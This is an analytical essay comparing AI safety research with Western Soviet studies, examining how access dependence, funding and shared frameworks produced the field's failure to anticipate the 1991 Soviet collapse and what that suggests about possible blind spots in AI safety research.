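# Collective blind spots in AI safety research: a comparison with Soviet studies

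## Two research fields and the question that connects them

A blind spot is a possibility that most of a research field overlooks or greatly underestimates despite available evidence for it. Soviet studies, the Western study of the Soviet Union, is a much-debated example. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, American specialists had been studying it for more than four decades, and very few had treated its end as a serious possibility. Scholars still disagree about why. Some blame the politics or judgement of individual specialists, while others blame the organisation of the field, meaning who admitted and paid the specialists and which theories they shared.

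AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, is younger than Soviet studies but also examines something powerful and partly closed to outsiders. If the organisation of Soviet studies helped to produce its error, AI safety research may be prone to the same kind of error. The strength of this analogy depends on how accurate the account of the Soviet case is and how similar the two fields are.

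### Soviet studies and the Soviet collapse

Soviet studies, also called Sovietology, was never a discipline with its own methods. *The Grand Surprise and Soviet Studies* (2007) lists its components as history, economics, geography, political science and sometimes sociology and anthropology. Both academics and government analysts worked in the field.

In the United States, Soviet studies grew out of the Second World War. Just before the country entered the war in 1941, the government had fewer than 20 people working on the Soviet Union, including support staff, according to a faculty survey by the National Council of Area Studies Associations, NCASA (1991). The historian David Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy* puts the number of government experts in March 1946 at around two dozen. Two years later the new CIA had 38 Soviet analysts, 12 of whom spoke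 any Russian. The war had meanwhile introduced professors to intelligence officers and foundation officials, and this network of "scholars, spies, and soldiers", as Engerman called it at the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2010), built the field. American universities had 64 faculty members in the field in 1951 and about 2,800 by 1991. The growth was uneven. Funding dried up around 1970, and by the mid-1980s universities were awarding half as many doctorates a year as a decade earlier.

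Most of these people did not make forecasts for a living. Of the faculty in the field's main American association, 34 percent were historians, 30 percent taught languages or literature, 17 percent were political scientists, and 5 percent were economists. Government analysts, who produced much of the work on Soviet economic and military strength, rarely joined the association. Kennedy-Pipe (1999) reports in *Getting it right, getting it wrong* that Robert Daniels, a historian who defended the field after 1991, objected that critics judged all of Soviet studies by its political scientists, when much of the other work was never meant to predict anything.

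The events that ended the Soviet Union took less than seven years. In March 1985 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, chose Mikhail Gorbachev as party leader. Gorbachev tried to revive a stagnating economy through perestroika, a restructuring of economic and political institutions, and glasnost, a loosening of controls on speech. National movements in the non-Russian republics used the new freedom to organise, and in November 1988 Estonia's legislature declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones. In 1989 Soviet voters got a limited choice of candidates for a new national legislature, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Party hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991. It failed within days, and the central government lost its hold on the republics. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and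 Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and the upper chamber of the Soviet legislature dissolved the state the next day, leaving fifteen independent countries.

### AI safety research and its double object

AI safety researchers study how to make an AI model pursue the aims its developers intend, how to find out what dangerous things it can do, how to interpret its internal computations, and what rules its developers should follow. The field began in the 2000s with a few philosophers and mathematicians, at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who reasoned about machines that did not yet exist. Philanthropists began making large grants in the mid-2010s. Around 2020, when large neural networks had come to seem the most likely route to powerful AI, the field's main focus shifted towards experiments on real models. The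 British and American governments founded safety institutes after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

AI safety research has also moved from universities to AI companies and nonprofits, which have more resources and can act faster, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Staff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) now work on the same problems as academics, civil servants and outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a company's models. Philanthropists, governments and the companies fund this work.

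Sovietologists had one object of study, the Soviet state, which also decided who could enter the country. AI safety researchers have two, the models and the companies that own them. They have to study both because the harm a model does depends partly on how quickly its owner releases it and whether the owner keeps its safety promises. Either can surprise researchers independently of the other. A model might have a dangerous ability that no test revealed, or a company might drop a safety rule under commercial pressure while its models behave as expected.

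AI safety researchers study both AI companies and AI models, which complicates the comparison with Soviet studies. Many of them work for the companies they study, whereas Sovietologists did not work for the Kremlin. But an experimenter can run one model thousands of times under varied conditions, which nobody could do with the Soviet Union, and some developers publish models for anyone to download and examine. The comparison might therefore hold for the study of AI companies but not for the study of AI models.

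### Access, money and shared assumptions

A structural feature is a property of how a whole field works, not an error by one of its members. Of the explanations for why Soviet studies failed to foresee the Soviet collapse, those that matter most for AI safety research are the field's dependence on access, its funding and its shared framework.

Access dependence means that researchers need permission from the subject of their research, or from its owner, to study it. NCASA notes that for several decades before a cultural exchange agreement of 1958, Americans had no opportunity to study in the Soviet Union. Afterwards they could go if Moscow agreed. Access dependence can mislead a field through ignorance, when researchers never see the evidence that would have changed their minds. This can happen without bad faith, and more candour would not fix it. Access dependence can also mislead a field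 through caution, when researchers see the evidence but soften what they publish to avoid losing their next visit.

Funding means who pays for the work and what they want from it. A funder can press for particular conclusions, but it also influences, less visibly, which questions researchers choose, because funded topics attract students and academic jobs. The effect on conclusions is easy to overstate. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Engerman described how the US Air Force paid Harvard to interview Soviet refugees in the early 1950s. The scholars reported a stable industrial society whose citizens broadly supported their government. This was not the answer many in the Air Force would have liked, since they, like many on the American right, wanted to push Soviet power back. Engerman also thinks this picture of stability later served people studying Soviet politics badly, so independence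 from the funder did not prevent error.

A shared framework is a set of assumptions, common to a field, that shape which questions its researchers think are worth asking. Soviet studies had two in succession. The totalitarian model, dominant from the 1950s, held that the state controlled society so completely that change from within was very unlikely. The pluralist model, which displaced it in universities during the 1970s, held that the state balanced competing interests and could adapt. Their supporters fought bitterly, but both models implied that the state would survive, whether by crushing opposition or by adjusting to its critics. In an interview for *Looking Back at Sovietology* (Abele, 1990), the Stanford historian Alexander Dallin said the totalitarian model "did not allow for serious change within the political system". In *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (1994), the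 sociologist Lipset and the philosopher Bence found a matching fault in the pluralist model, which made its users insensitive to the need for any change of system.

Researchers in a field can therefore argue a great deal and still share a framework. *The Day of the Soviet Watchers*, a press profile of the leading specialists, sorts their institutions into hard-line ones, such as Harvard and the Hoover Institution, and less rigid ones, such as Columbia and Brookings. In the profile, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Brookings said they were divided over how far the Soviet system could reform itself and how Washington should handle arms control and foreign policy. He did not include whether the system would last among these differences.

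In practice the features overlap. Nearly all the scholarship was about Russia, although national movements in the other republics did much to break up the Soviet Union. Engerman attributes this neglect partly to the difficulty of the languages, lack of access to the regions and a general belief that only Moscow mattered. Modernisation theory also held that national identity would fade as societies industrialised. Lack of access and modernisation theory both discouraged study of the other republics, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

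### What counts as a miss

"They failed to predict the collapse" can mean at least three things, and the charges differ in weight.

The mildest charge is getting the date wrong. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and he expected a breakdown in the 1980s. He was off by some years but right about the breakdown, which mattered more. A more serious charge is failing to predict the collapse at all. This applies to scholars who described a country in trouble but offered no view, or a wrong one, on how the trouble would end. The most serious is holding a view of the country that left no room for collapse, so that no news could have led the scholar to expect one.

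Whether failure to predict the event deserves blame depends on what anyone could have predicted. In 1958 the sociologist Daniel Bell, in *Ten Theories in Search of Reality*, distinguished "crescive" from "enacted" change. Crescive changes are slow social processes with their own momentum, such as urbanisation or declining economic growth. Enacted changes are conscious decisions by rulers, such as a declaration of war. Bell thought that social scientists could identify crescive changes and chart their direction, but would often fail to predict enacted ones, because accident and folly influence them. He granted that at crucial moments one kind of change depends on the other.

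The Soviet collapse involved both crescive changes, which build up slowly, and enacted changes, which people decide on. Economic stagnation and the loss of faith in official ideology were crescive. Gorbachev's decision to hold elections and the declaration of 8 December 1991 were enacted. On Bell's view, no one should blame a scholar in 1980 for failing to foresee either decision. The distinction applies fairly well to AI companies, where the growth of computing power is crescive and a board's decision to release a model is enacted. It applies less well to the models themselves. Developers decide to train a model, but nobody decides on every ability it turns out to have, and a new ability may not build up slowly where observers can track it.

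Lipset and Bence based a modest standard on Bell's distinction. They asked specialists for a description of Soviet conditions in the 1980s that "left open, at least implicitly, the possibility of what actually happened", not for a prediction of what Gorbachev would do. They concluded that most of the field failed by that standard. They also argued that a specialist who ruled out revolutionary change was making a forecast no less daring than a forecast of revolution.

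Some of the field's defenders reject the verdict. The political scientist Stephen White, in the same debate as Daniels, conceded that few colleagues had expected communist rule to collapse, but argued that the profession broadly agreed that Soviet socialism was in deep and systemic crisis. This is a fair reply to the charge that Sovietologists saw nothing wrong, but a weaker one to Lipset and Bence, who complained that scholars knew of the trends and did not draw a conclusion from them that would have seemed obvious elsewhere.

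Their standard can be too easy to meet, because a writer who says that anything might happen has left collapse open. A useful description has to name a way the event could come about and treat it as a serious possibility. Richard Pipes of Harvard did that in 1984, when he wrote of a possible "revolutionary situation" that could end in reform or in revolution.

### When a feature counts as a cause

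Finding that Soviet studies depended on access, or that its researchers shared a framework, does not show that either one caused the field's error. Most of the field's features were also present in fields that nobody accuses of similar errors. A structural feature counts as a likely cause if it was present in the field, it was weaker among the people who got the matter right, and a known mechanism links it to the error.

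A small example shows how the test works and how little it can establish with so few data. In 1969 the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski edited a book in which fourteen contributors considered the Soviet future. By Lipset and Bence's count, four of the six non-academics and two of the eight scholars treated collapse as a serious possibility. In their account, scholars took the state's long-term existence for granted and set out to explain how it worked, so they looked for whatever held it together, while critical journalists and politicians looked for what might break. On its face this meets all three conditions for a shared academic framework. But if the six positive answers had fallen at random among the fourteen contributors, a split at least this unfavourable to the scholars would still occur about one time in six. Political opinion could also explain the gap, since Lipset and Bence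 thought that most Sovietologists were left-liberal and therefore slow to believe that planning and state ownership would fail. With fourteen people, nobody can separate the effect of a university post from the effect of political opinion.

Groups that lacked some of these features also missed the collapse. Michael Cox, who edited the essays that Kennedy-Pipe reviewed, acknowledged that international relations theorists missed it. East European dissidents did too. They needed no visa to observe communist rule and owed nothing to American foundations. Lipset and Bence still judged them no less surprised than Western observers, even though the most hopeful dissidents believed that civil society would eventually corner the state. This counts against any explanation based on access or money alone. It also suggests that the collapse may have been very hard for anyone to foresee, a possibility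 the debate tends to neglect.

The deeper difficulty is that people study Sovietology's organisation because Sovietology failed. Researchers in other fields with the same dependence on access and the same narrow funding may have got their large questions right, and those fields would be missing from the comparison because nobody investigated them. A single case chosen for its failure can suggest causes of error and mechanisms to look for, but it cannot show how often those causes lead to error. AI safety research has also had no event like the Soviet collapse of 1991 against which to judge its researchers, so any features it shares with Sovietology are a reason to look for blind spots but do not prove that they exist.

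## What Soviet specialists wrote before 1991

By 1987 Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for two years, and Western specialists disagreed about how far his reforms could go. Lipset and Bence compare Archie Brown, a leading British scholar who was hopeful, with William Odom, a general and one of the US Army's senior Soviet analysts, who was sceptical.

Brown warned against counting only a full market economy as real reform. He thought Gorbachev could do much without going that far: shift decisions from Moscow to lower levels, offer a choice of candidates in elections within the party or to the soviets (the state's councils), weaken the ministries and give more room to the market. The party and the state would still have a role in the economy, though a different one.

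Odom thought Gorbachev only wanted to revive the old system. He argued that any large improvement in living standards and legal rights would soon force a change of system, and that Gorbachev could not want such a change because he had almost no chance of controlling it.

Events soon went beyond the limits Brown had set. By 1990 separatist governments had taken office in several republics, and prominent communists were publicly leaving the party. In *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, the Harvard scholar Mark Kramer (2025) cites Brown as one of the few who expected boldness from the start, and notes that even they had to keep raising their estimates.

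Odom came closer to predicting the collapse than he seems to have realised. He described how reform would destroy the system, but dismissed that outcome because he thought no Soviet leader would choose it. He did not consider that a leader might start reforms without seeing where they would lead. According to Kramer, Gorbachev was such a leader. He did not take office intending radical political change, and would probably not have attempted it if his first economic measures had worked.

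Behind the disagreement over Gorbachev was an older one about how the Soviet state worked, between supporters of the totalitarian and pluralist models.

### The totalitarian model

Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), by Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave the totalitarian model its standard form. All three writers regarded Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as examples of a new form of government. Friedrich and Brzezinski listed six traits, which Abele reprints: an official ideology, a single party usually led by one man, a terroristic police, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed economy.

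These traits reinforced one another. Every organisation, whether economic, cultural or social, belonged to one hierarchy with the dictator at the top. Officials could compete within it, but no group could act independently of the centre. Terror and surveillance deterred opponents, and propaganda mobilised everyone else. An opposition would have had no organisation, newspaper or weapons. The ideology called for a complete remaking of human nature, so the rulers had no natural stopping point. Someone who accepted this picture would expect such a regime to fall only if defeated from outside, as Hitler's had been. Theodore Draper, in an essay on the collapse for The New York Review of Books, recalled that almost everyone had expected that Soviet communism "would have to be killed".

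The scholars who developed the totalitarian model were less rigid than their later reputation suggests. Friedrich and Brzezinski wrote of "islands of separateness", such as the family and the churches, which the state had not remade. At a conference in 1953, the political scientist Karl Deutsch argued that a totalitarian government has to be fairly predictable to win loyalty, but that the more predictable it becomes, the less totalitarian it can remain. He thought this would make the survival of such regimes increasingly doubtful over generations. Arendt found him too optimistic. From the 1960s onwards, Brzezinski kept asking whether the Soviet system would transform itself or degenerate, and in 1970 he named "political disintegration" as one possible result.

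So a scholar could start from the totalitarian model and arrive at collapse, by asking how the controls would wear out. Few did.

The Soviet Union began to depart from the totalitarian model early. Stalin died in 1953, three years before Friedrich and Brzezinski published. Mass terror ended, no one inherited Stalin's personal power, and in 1956 his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced his crimes in a secret speech. Alexander Dallin, the Stanford historian whom Abele interviewed with Odom, recalled that specialists at first expected Stalinism to continue without Stalin and took time to accept that it would not. Stephen Cohen, a leading critic of the model, wrote in 1985 that its supporters had discussed a gradual move away from terror and had generally ruled it out. Specialists had therefore missed one large change in the Soviet Union well before 1991, and the pluralist model was partly an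 attempt to correct that mistake.

### The pluralist model

Many of the scholars who entered the field in the 1960s distrusted American foreign policy because of the Vietnam War, and some had visited the Soviet Union on exchanges and found it less rigid than they had read. Gordon Skilling of the University of Toronto cautiously began to change the field's approach, and Jerry Hough, later at Duke University, took the change furthest.

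Pluralists argued that in all modern societies, armies, ministries, regions and scientific experts have different interests, which rulers cannot abolish because they depend on the people who hold them. In their view, the Soviet leadership listened to these groups and settled disputes between them. Ordinary citizens got enough out of this arrangement to accept it, and some pluralists called it a "social contract". Pluralists thought that a leadership that responded to pressure could carry out reforms when it needed them.

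Hough wrote in 1977 that the party mostly stepped in when ministries and other bodies brought it their conflicts. He compared the contrast between Soviet and Western politics to the difference between calling a bottle 55 percent full and calling it 55 percent empty. Pluralists looked for group politics in, for example, readers' letters to Soviet newspapers or small variations in the vote for the communist list, without denying the censorship, the shortages or the party's monopoly of organisation. Odom objected that they applied Western words such as "participation" to Soviet practices that were different. He said the KGB was destroying the dissident movement while scholars were finding more and more interest groups.

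One textbook shows how the field's views shifted. Merle Fainsod's *How Russia Is Ruled* (1953) applied the totalitarian model, and Fainsod later treated collapse as a serious possibility in the collection Brzezinski edited in 1969. In 1979 Hough published a thoroughly rewritten version of the textbook, *How the Soviet Union Is Governed*. In the final chapter, on the country's future, which he wrote himself, he concluded that any change was "highly likely to retain the framework of the present system".

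Draper collected Hough's later forecasts. In 1987 Hough thought the Soviet Union's many nationalities made it safer, because they would restrain Russian intellectuals who wanted real elections. In 1988 he was certain that Gorbachev would succeed enough to keep politics stable "at least well into the 1990s". In 1990 he expected Gorbachev to remain in power until at least 1995 and saw no sign that the republics could demand more than limited sovereignty. Draper treated Hough as representative of the field's optimists but also as their leader, so the average pluralist may have been less wrong than these forecasts suggest.

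Hough also made one of the field's best predictions. He gathered what biographical information he could about younger Soviet officials and tracked their careers, and by 1980 he had identified Gorbachev and a few others as likely to bring great changes. Some scholars of the older school dismissed the idea, arguing that the party had trained the new generation to think like its elders. *The Perils of Russia-Watching*, a Christian Science Monitor article from October 1990, judged the whole profession harshly and rated the revisionists (critics of the totalitarian model) above their opponents only for having expected change.

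### What the rival camps agreed on

The Soviet system ended because a leader attempted serious reform and the system could not survive it. Pluralists such as Hough were ready for such a leader but thought the system could adapt. Supporters of the totalitarian model, such as Odom, doubted that it could adapt but did not expect a leader to attempt serious reform. In 1987, both men still expected the Soviet system to last.

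Specialists knew in the 1970s that they tended to rule out too much, and they argued about it in print. *Comments on Professor Dallin's "Bias and Blunders in American Studies"*, a reply in *Slavic Review* to Dallin's critique of the field, describes him as holding that specialists restricted the possible outcomes mainly in one direction, towards "hard" or pessimistic views of the Soviet future. It counts at least as many failures on the "soft" side. Both may have been right, but they were arguing over whether colleagues expected too much repression or too much reform, and neither position covered the possibility that the Soviet state would cease to exist.

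Open disagreement therefore did little to protect the field from shared mistakes. The two camps exposed real faults in each other's models, but neither had reason to attack the assumption, which both held, that the state would last. In *Post-Sovietology Blues*, Rutland calls this "a kind of groupthink" and finds doubts about the system's viability only on the far left and far right.

Critics still disagree about which model did more damage. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* sets out the case against the totalitarian model. Specialists who believed that an all-powerful state decided everything saw no point in studying political participation or the formation of parties, so they studied a few dozen leaders and compared communist countries only with one another. Lipset and Bence think the pluralist model was worse, because it played down the differences between communist and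 democratic government. They call the totalitarian model the field's most fruitful.

If one of the models had been the whole cause, supporters of the other should have done clearly better as a group, but they did not. This suggests that fierce debates in AI safety research are weak evidence against a blind spot, and that the assumptions all sides share matter more.

### Who did better, and how

Brzezinski's 1969 collection is a rare record of expectations written down long before the Soviet Union collapsed. Six of its fourteen contributors, most of them from outside universities, thought collapse was a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Lipset and Bence refer to a table in Brzezinski's concluding chapter, which suggests that he classified the contributors' views in 1969, without hindsight. The count shows that collapse was a respectable subject at the time. One contributor,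 the British writer Robert Conquest, warned that the political system no longer suited the society and economy, and that change might be "sudden and catastrophic".

The people whose work held up better than the specialists' had no common method, but several used publicly available information. Murray Feshbach, an American demographer, went through Soviet health statistics in the 1970s and found that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, while the opposite was happening in every industrialised country outside the communist world. Most specialists at the time thought that Soviet living conditions were improving, and the CIA's estimates of Soviet output seemed to support them. Feshbach showed that something was going badly wrong in a country his colleagues described as stable, though he did not forecast a collapse.

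In France, Emmanuel Todd, who had trained in historical demography, used figures on infant mortality and foreign trade to argue in a 1976 book that the Soviet Union was falling behind even its East European satellites. He expected badly managed reforms to break up the country as the non-Russian republics left. Todd thus connected two ideas that Western specialists kept separate, that the Soviet Union would attempt reform and that its system was too weak to survive it.

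In 1979 the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan used similar evidence in *Newsweek*, where he wrote that the Soviet system "could blow up" because of the economic downturn, rising death rates and tension between nationalities. In January 1980 he told the Senate that the break-up of the Soviet empire might well be the defining event of the decade.

The sociologist Randall Collins started from a general view of empires. In an essay written in 1980, he argued that the Soviet Union had overextended itself economically, militarily and politically and was entering a decline. He expected that once power at the centre broke down, Moscow would be unable to hold the Baltic republics, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. He added that even privileged people had lost faith in the official ideology. Collins had trouble getting academic journals to accept the essay, and it appeared in 1986 in a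 book of his own. Lipset and Bence say this was because it contradicted accepted wisdom. That is plausible, but journals reject papers for many reasons, and a single case cannot show that they kept out forecasts of collapse.

There is better evidence that respectable scholars avoided the subject. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, the political scientist Singer describes declining an invitation to a 1985 conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia", as several colleagues also did. They objected to the sponsor, which they associated with the Unification Church, and to the many ardent cold warriors who had endorsed the event. After reading the conference's four volumes, Singer judged it a serious undertaking and apologised to the organisers. The refusal was reasonable, because a doubtful sponsor is often a fair sign of doubtful work, but it kept these scholars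 out of a discussion of the right question.

Two other forecasters relied on watching how people behaved under communist rule. Andrei Amalrik, writing from Moscow, said his essay was based on observation, not research. He argued that educated professionals wanted the rule of law, while workers and collective farmers resented their lot. He thought rising living standards were keeping the peace for the moment, but if they stalled, anger would break out and the state would be too weak to hold down the non-Russian nationalities.

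Bernard Levin, a columnist for *The Times* of London, wrote in September 1977 that the future leaders of a Soviet revolt were already in office. They obeyed orders and repeated the official line even in private, but they had admitted the truth about their country to themselves. He based this on Czechoslovakia, where dissent had grown inside the ruling elite. He predicted that enough such people would eventually reach the Politburo, recognise one another and stop pretending, without a general strike or fighting in the streets. He wrote that nobody could usefully guess the date, then proposed 14 July 1989 "for neatness' sake", the two hundredth anniversary of the storming of the Bastille. Lipset and Bence are therefore too generous in crediting him with predicting the year.

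Closer study of the republics would not have been enough to predict how the Soviet Union would break up. Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, a French historian, suggested in 1978 that it might break up along the borders of its republics, which it did. But she expected the pressure to come from the growing Muslim population of Central Asia. Alexandre Bennigsen, another expert on the region, expected an eventual Muslim rebellion. As Kramer points out, no separatist movements emerged in Central Asia, and its governments firmly supported keeping the Soviet state. Ukraine played no part in Carrère d'Encausse's forecast, though its vote for independence on 1 December 1991 left the union with little chance of surviving.

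### Were they just lucky?

People had been predicting the end of the Soviet Union since its beginning. If enough of them kept predicting it, some were bound to look wise in 1991, whatever their reasons.

Michel Garder, a French officer born in Russia, argued in a 1965 book that a decaying party could not reach a compromise with the country's technical elite. He expected the regime to fall by 1970, probably to a non-communist takeover with military help. Frederick Barghoorn of Yale dismissed the book as the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions and wrote that successful political systems are tenacious. When the Soviet Union did fall, Garder acknowledged that it had lasted longer than he expected.

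The record supported Barghoorn, but a long run of correct forecasts of continuity is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the country. Someone who predicted every New Year's Day from 1923 to 1991 that the Soviet Union would last the year would have been right 68 times out of 69, a score no forecaster of collapse could match. The same person would have given no warning in January 1991, the year the country collapsed.

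It is more useful to compare how each person thought the end would come with how it came.

| Forecaster | Published | Expected course | Where events differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garder | 1965 | Takeover by the technical elite with military help, by 1970 | Party leaders began the changes, two decades later |
| Amalrik | 1970 | War with China, then unrest and national revolts, in the early 1980s | There was no war with China |
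| Todd | 1976 | Mishandled reforms, then secession of the republics | Close to what happened |
| Levin | 1977 | Reformers rise to the Politburo and change the system peacefully | The country also broke up |
| Carrère d'Encausse | 1978 | Population growth in Central Asia strains the union until it splits | Central Asia did not try to leave |
| Collins | 1986, written 1980 | An overextended empire loses its outer regions | Central Asia did not try to leave |

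Kramer distinguishes the Soviet system, which was communist rule with its single party, official ideology and planned economy, from the Soviet state, which was the union of republics that Moscow governed. Levin foresaw the end of the system, while Collins was mainly concerned with the state. One could have ended without the other. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians elected as their republic's president in mid-1991, hoped to keep most of the union together under Russian control, and gave up only when Ukraine chose to leave. A specialist who correctly expected communist rule to fail would still have had no strong reason to expect fifteen separate countries.

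Amalrik's essay holds up less well than its title. He named some of the right weaknesses, above all nationalism, but his timetable depended on a war with China that never came. Draper calls him a "dubious prophet" for that reason. This seems a little harsh, since Amalrik saw that the state was fragile enough for a lost war to break it apart. But without the war, he had no clear account of what would cause the crisis.

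Sociologists later had a similar argument about Collins. *Dear wsnetters*, a message sent to an academic mailing list in 1995, questioned how much his writings before 1990 had really predicted. Sanderson (1995) insisted in his reply, *re: collapse*, that Collins had made the prediction. But he was not convinced by Collins's explanation, so he allowed that the prediction might have been luck.

Brzezinski's record is also hard to score, because a writer who describes many futures over twenty years will probably describe the right one at some point. Lipset and Bence praise him for repeatedly raising the possibility of collapse. But in 1976 he also wrote that social change would take several generations to show in Soviet politics, and in 1989 he listed five possible futures for the country and judged break-up much less likely than renewed stagnation.

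Lipset and Bence chose their successful forecasters after 1991, and nobody has counted the people who used the same methods and were wrong. Their examples therefore cannot show that demography or the theory of empires reliably predicts the end of a state. They do show that the mortality figures were in print, the national tensions were visible, and people who took them seriously could describe a plausible route to collapse ten or fifteen years ahead. That is enough to call the field's neglect of collapse a blind spot. Some scholars reply that revolutions are unpredictable by nature. That would excuse the specialists for missing the date, but it would not justify confidence that the state would survive.

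### Political sympathies or the wrong question

Lipset and Bence blame two things for the specialists' failure: their left-liberal politics and their habit of asking what kept the Soviet system going.

Lipset and Bence themselves describe a difficulty with the political explanation. Few conservatives expected communism to break down, even though they believed that it was exploitative, that it defied economic logic and that many Soviet citizens opposed it. They thought the police, the army and the propaganda were strong enough to hold the country indefinitely. Jeane Kirkpatrick, who became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that there was no historical reason to expect radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. She later admitted that she had overestimated how long they could last.

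Specialists' politics seem to have affected the reasons they gave for Soviet stability more than whether they expected it. If left-liberal sympathy had been the main cause of their error, most conservative specialists should have seen the collapse coming. Lipset and Bence also offer no survey of specialists' opinions to support the claim that most leaned left. Their list of people who did better is politically mixed. Levin and Reagan, who said in several speeches that communism was failing, came from the right, and Moynihan came from the anti-Stalinist left. Lipset had left the Trotskyist movement and become a severe critic of the Soviet Union, so he may have been inclined to think well of that tradition.

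The question specialists asked explains their blind spot better, because both camps asked it. Scholars who saw an all-powerful state and scholars who saw a skilful mediator were both explaining why the system held together. Seweryn Bialer of Columbia, one of the most prominent specialists, published an essay called "Sources of Soviet Stability" as late as 1988. Rutland similarly argues that because the party and the plan had existed for decades, the academic's job was to explain how they worked.

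Odom told Abele that terror, one of the six totalitarian traits, had largely gone after Stalin. Scholars might have done better, he suggested, to ask how the other five would work without it. He answered that local bosses would ignore the centre, officials would steal, managers would fake their results and the country would become harder to hold together. This describes the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev, its leader from 1964 to 1982, rather well, and it needs no new theory. But Odom gave this answer in 1989, when the Brezhnev years were already well understood.

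No one has measured how much the choice of question mattered. The choice was defensible, because the dictatorship had survived famine, purges and a German invasion, and that survival needed explaining. Scholars asking what might destroy it would also have produced more forecasts like Garder's. A field still needs some people to do that work, and Soviet studies left most of it to outsiders and a few specialists such as Feshbach.

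Kramer judges the specialists less harshly. He agrees that events surprised nearly all of them, that Bialer's emphasis on stability was misguided and that none of the usual frameworks helped anyone foresee what happened. But he rejects Christopher Xenakis's charge, in a 2002 book, that most American experts failed to anticipate virtually any kind of change. He calls their work before 1991 "mixed", partly because they had little reliable information, and he thinks many of their studies have lasted well. He also stresses how much depended on chance. Viktor Grishin nearly became leader instead of Gorbachev in 1985, and under Grishin the Soviet Union might have gone on declining for years.

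A specialist who announced in 1984 that the Soviet Union would be gone by 1991 would therefore have been claiming more than anyone could know. Lipset and Bence criticize specialists for ruling out the collapse, not for failing to make such a prediction. Kramer largely concedes this point when discussing stability theories. The three still disagree about how much blame the specialists deserve.

Dallin had accepted a standard close to theirs while the Soviet Union still existed. In a 1989 interview with Abele, he said that prediction was a poor test of a scholar, but that what happens should at least fall within the range the scholar thinks possible. He admitted that he and most colleagues had overestimated the system's strength, and he refused to blame Soviet secrecy alone, because "some of our estimates were just wrong". He would not say whether the system would survive, but he said that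 reports of its collapse were probably exaggerated.

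## How access and funding shaped Soviet studies

Records from the exchange programmes between the United States and the Soviet Union show who applied, what they wanted to study and whom Moscow turned away. Researchers can use these records to check how much Soviet secrecy contributed to the specialists' mistakes. They can use grant totals and Engerman's histories of the field to check how much funding contributed.

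In January 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a cultural exchange agreement that reopened Soviet universities to Americans, and they renewed it every two years. The Inter-University Committee on Travel Grants, a group of American universities, chose the American candidates. According to *Our History* by the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), leading universities founded IREX in 1968 with support from the Ford Foundation, the State Department and others, and it took over the Committee's work in 1969. The fullest account of both bodies is Byrnes (1976), *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Byrnes was one of the Committee's administrators, so his figures are well informed, but he was also defending his own record when he complained that IREX was too soft on Moscow.

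### How an American scholar reached Moscow

The Committee interviewed applicants and sent the names and study plans of those it chose to the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education. The Ministry decided whom to accept and assigned them to universities. The Soviet Foreign Ministry then had to issue a visa, and four times it refused one to a scholar the education ministry had accepted. Once in the country, a young American needed the backing of a Soviet professor to enter an archive or to travel. Even an overnight research trip required approval from four offices, including a police office. One participant spent more than forty hours getting permission to go from Moscow to Leningrad, although the Ministry had already approved the trip.

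The United States and the Soviet Union each offered exchange places in return for places from the other. The main programme had fifty places a year in the early 1960s, but in 1964 the Committee cut it to forty in protest at Soviet refusals. By 1975 about 650 young American scholars had spent an academic year in the Soviet Union. Senior scholars and language teachers brought the total to just over 1,000 in seventeen years.

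The two countries exchanged equal numbers of visitors, but the Americans had less access to research. Soviet visitors, four-fifths of them in science or technology, worked in American universities, where most American research took place. Most Soviet research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, over which the Soviet education ministry had little influence. The ministry placed one of the 52 young Americans it accepted for 1975–76 in an Academy institute. The State Department also turned people away, refusing 47 of 457 Soviet nominees between 1958 and 1969, mostly in scientific fields with military uses.

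### Refused topics and topics nobody proposed

Over the same years the Soviet government refused 55 of the 390 young Americans the Committee nominated, or one in seven. Up to 1974 it refused one in nine senior scholars. Byrnes found that most of those refused wanted to study subjects Moscow considered politically sensitive, such as modern politics, foreign policy, the economy, religion or the national minorities. No American got in to study the central government, the Communist Party or the relations between them. Five of the twelve who wanted to study the economy did not get in. The Ministry advised one of them, whose subject was land rent and prices on collective farms, to read Khrushchev's speeches instead.

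The refusal rate of one in seven understates the restriction, because applicants learned what to avoid. Nobody applied to study the purges, the lives of Soviet leaders, antisemitism, religion in Soviet life, or productivity in farming and industry. In its first seven years the Committee sent 83 historians, none to work on anything recent or sensitive. None of the 35 participants in 1971–72 was a political scientist, and only four had projects on the twentieth century. If every applicant had avoided every forbidden subject, the refusal rate would have been zero even though the restriction was complete. Anyone checking for the same problem in AI safety research should therefore look for questions that no one asks permission to study, as well as requests that companies turn down.

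Some of these scholars would have chosen medieval history anyway. But when the Ministry relaxed its rules in 1973 and 1974, suitable applicants turned up quickly. For 1974–75 it accepted eight political scientists, three sociologists and two economists. The State Department was also pressing for contemporary topics by then, so the relaxed rules may not explain the whole change. Still, the speed of the change suggests that Soviet restrictions caused part of the earlier gap.

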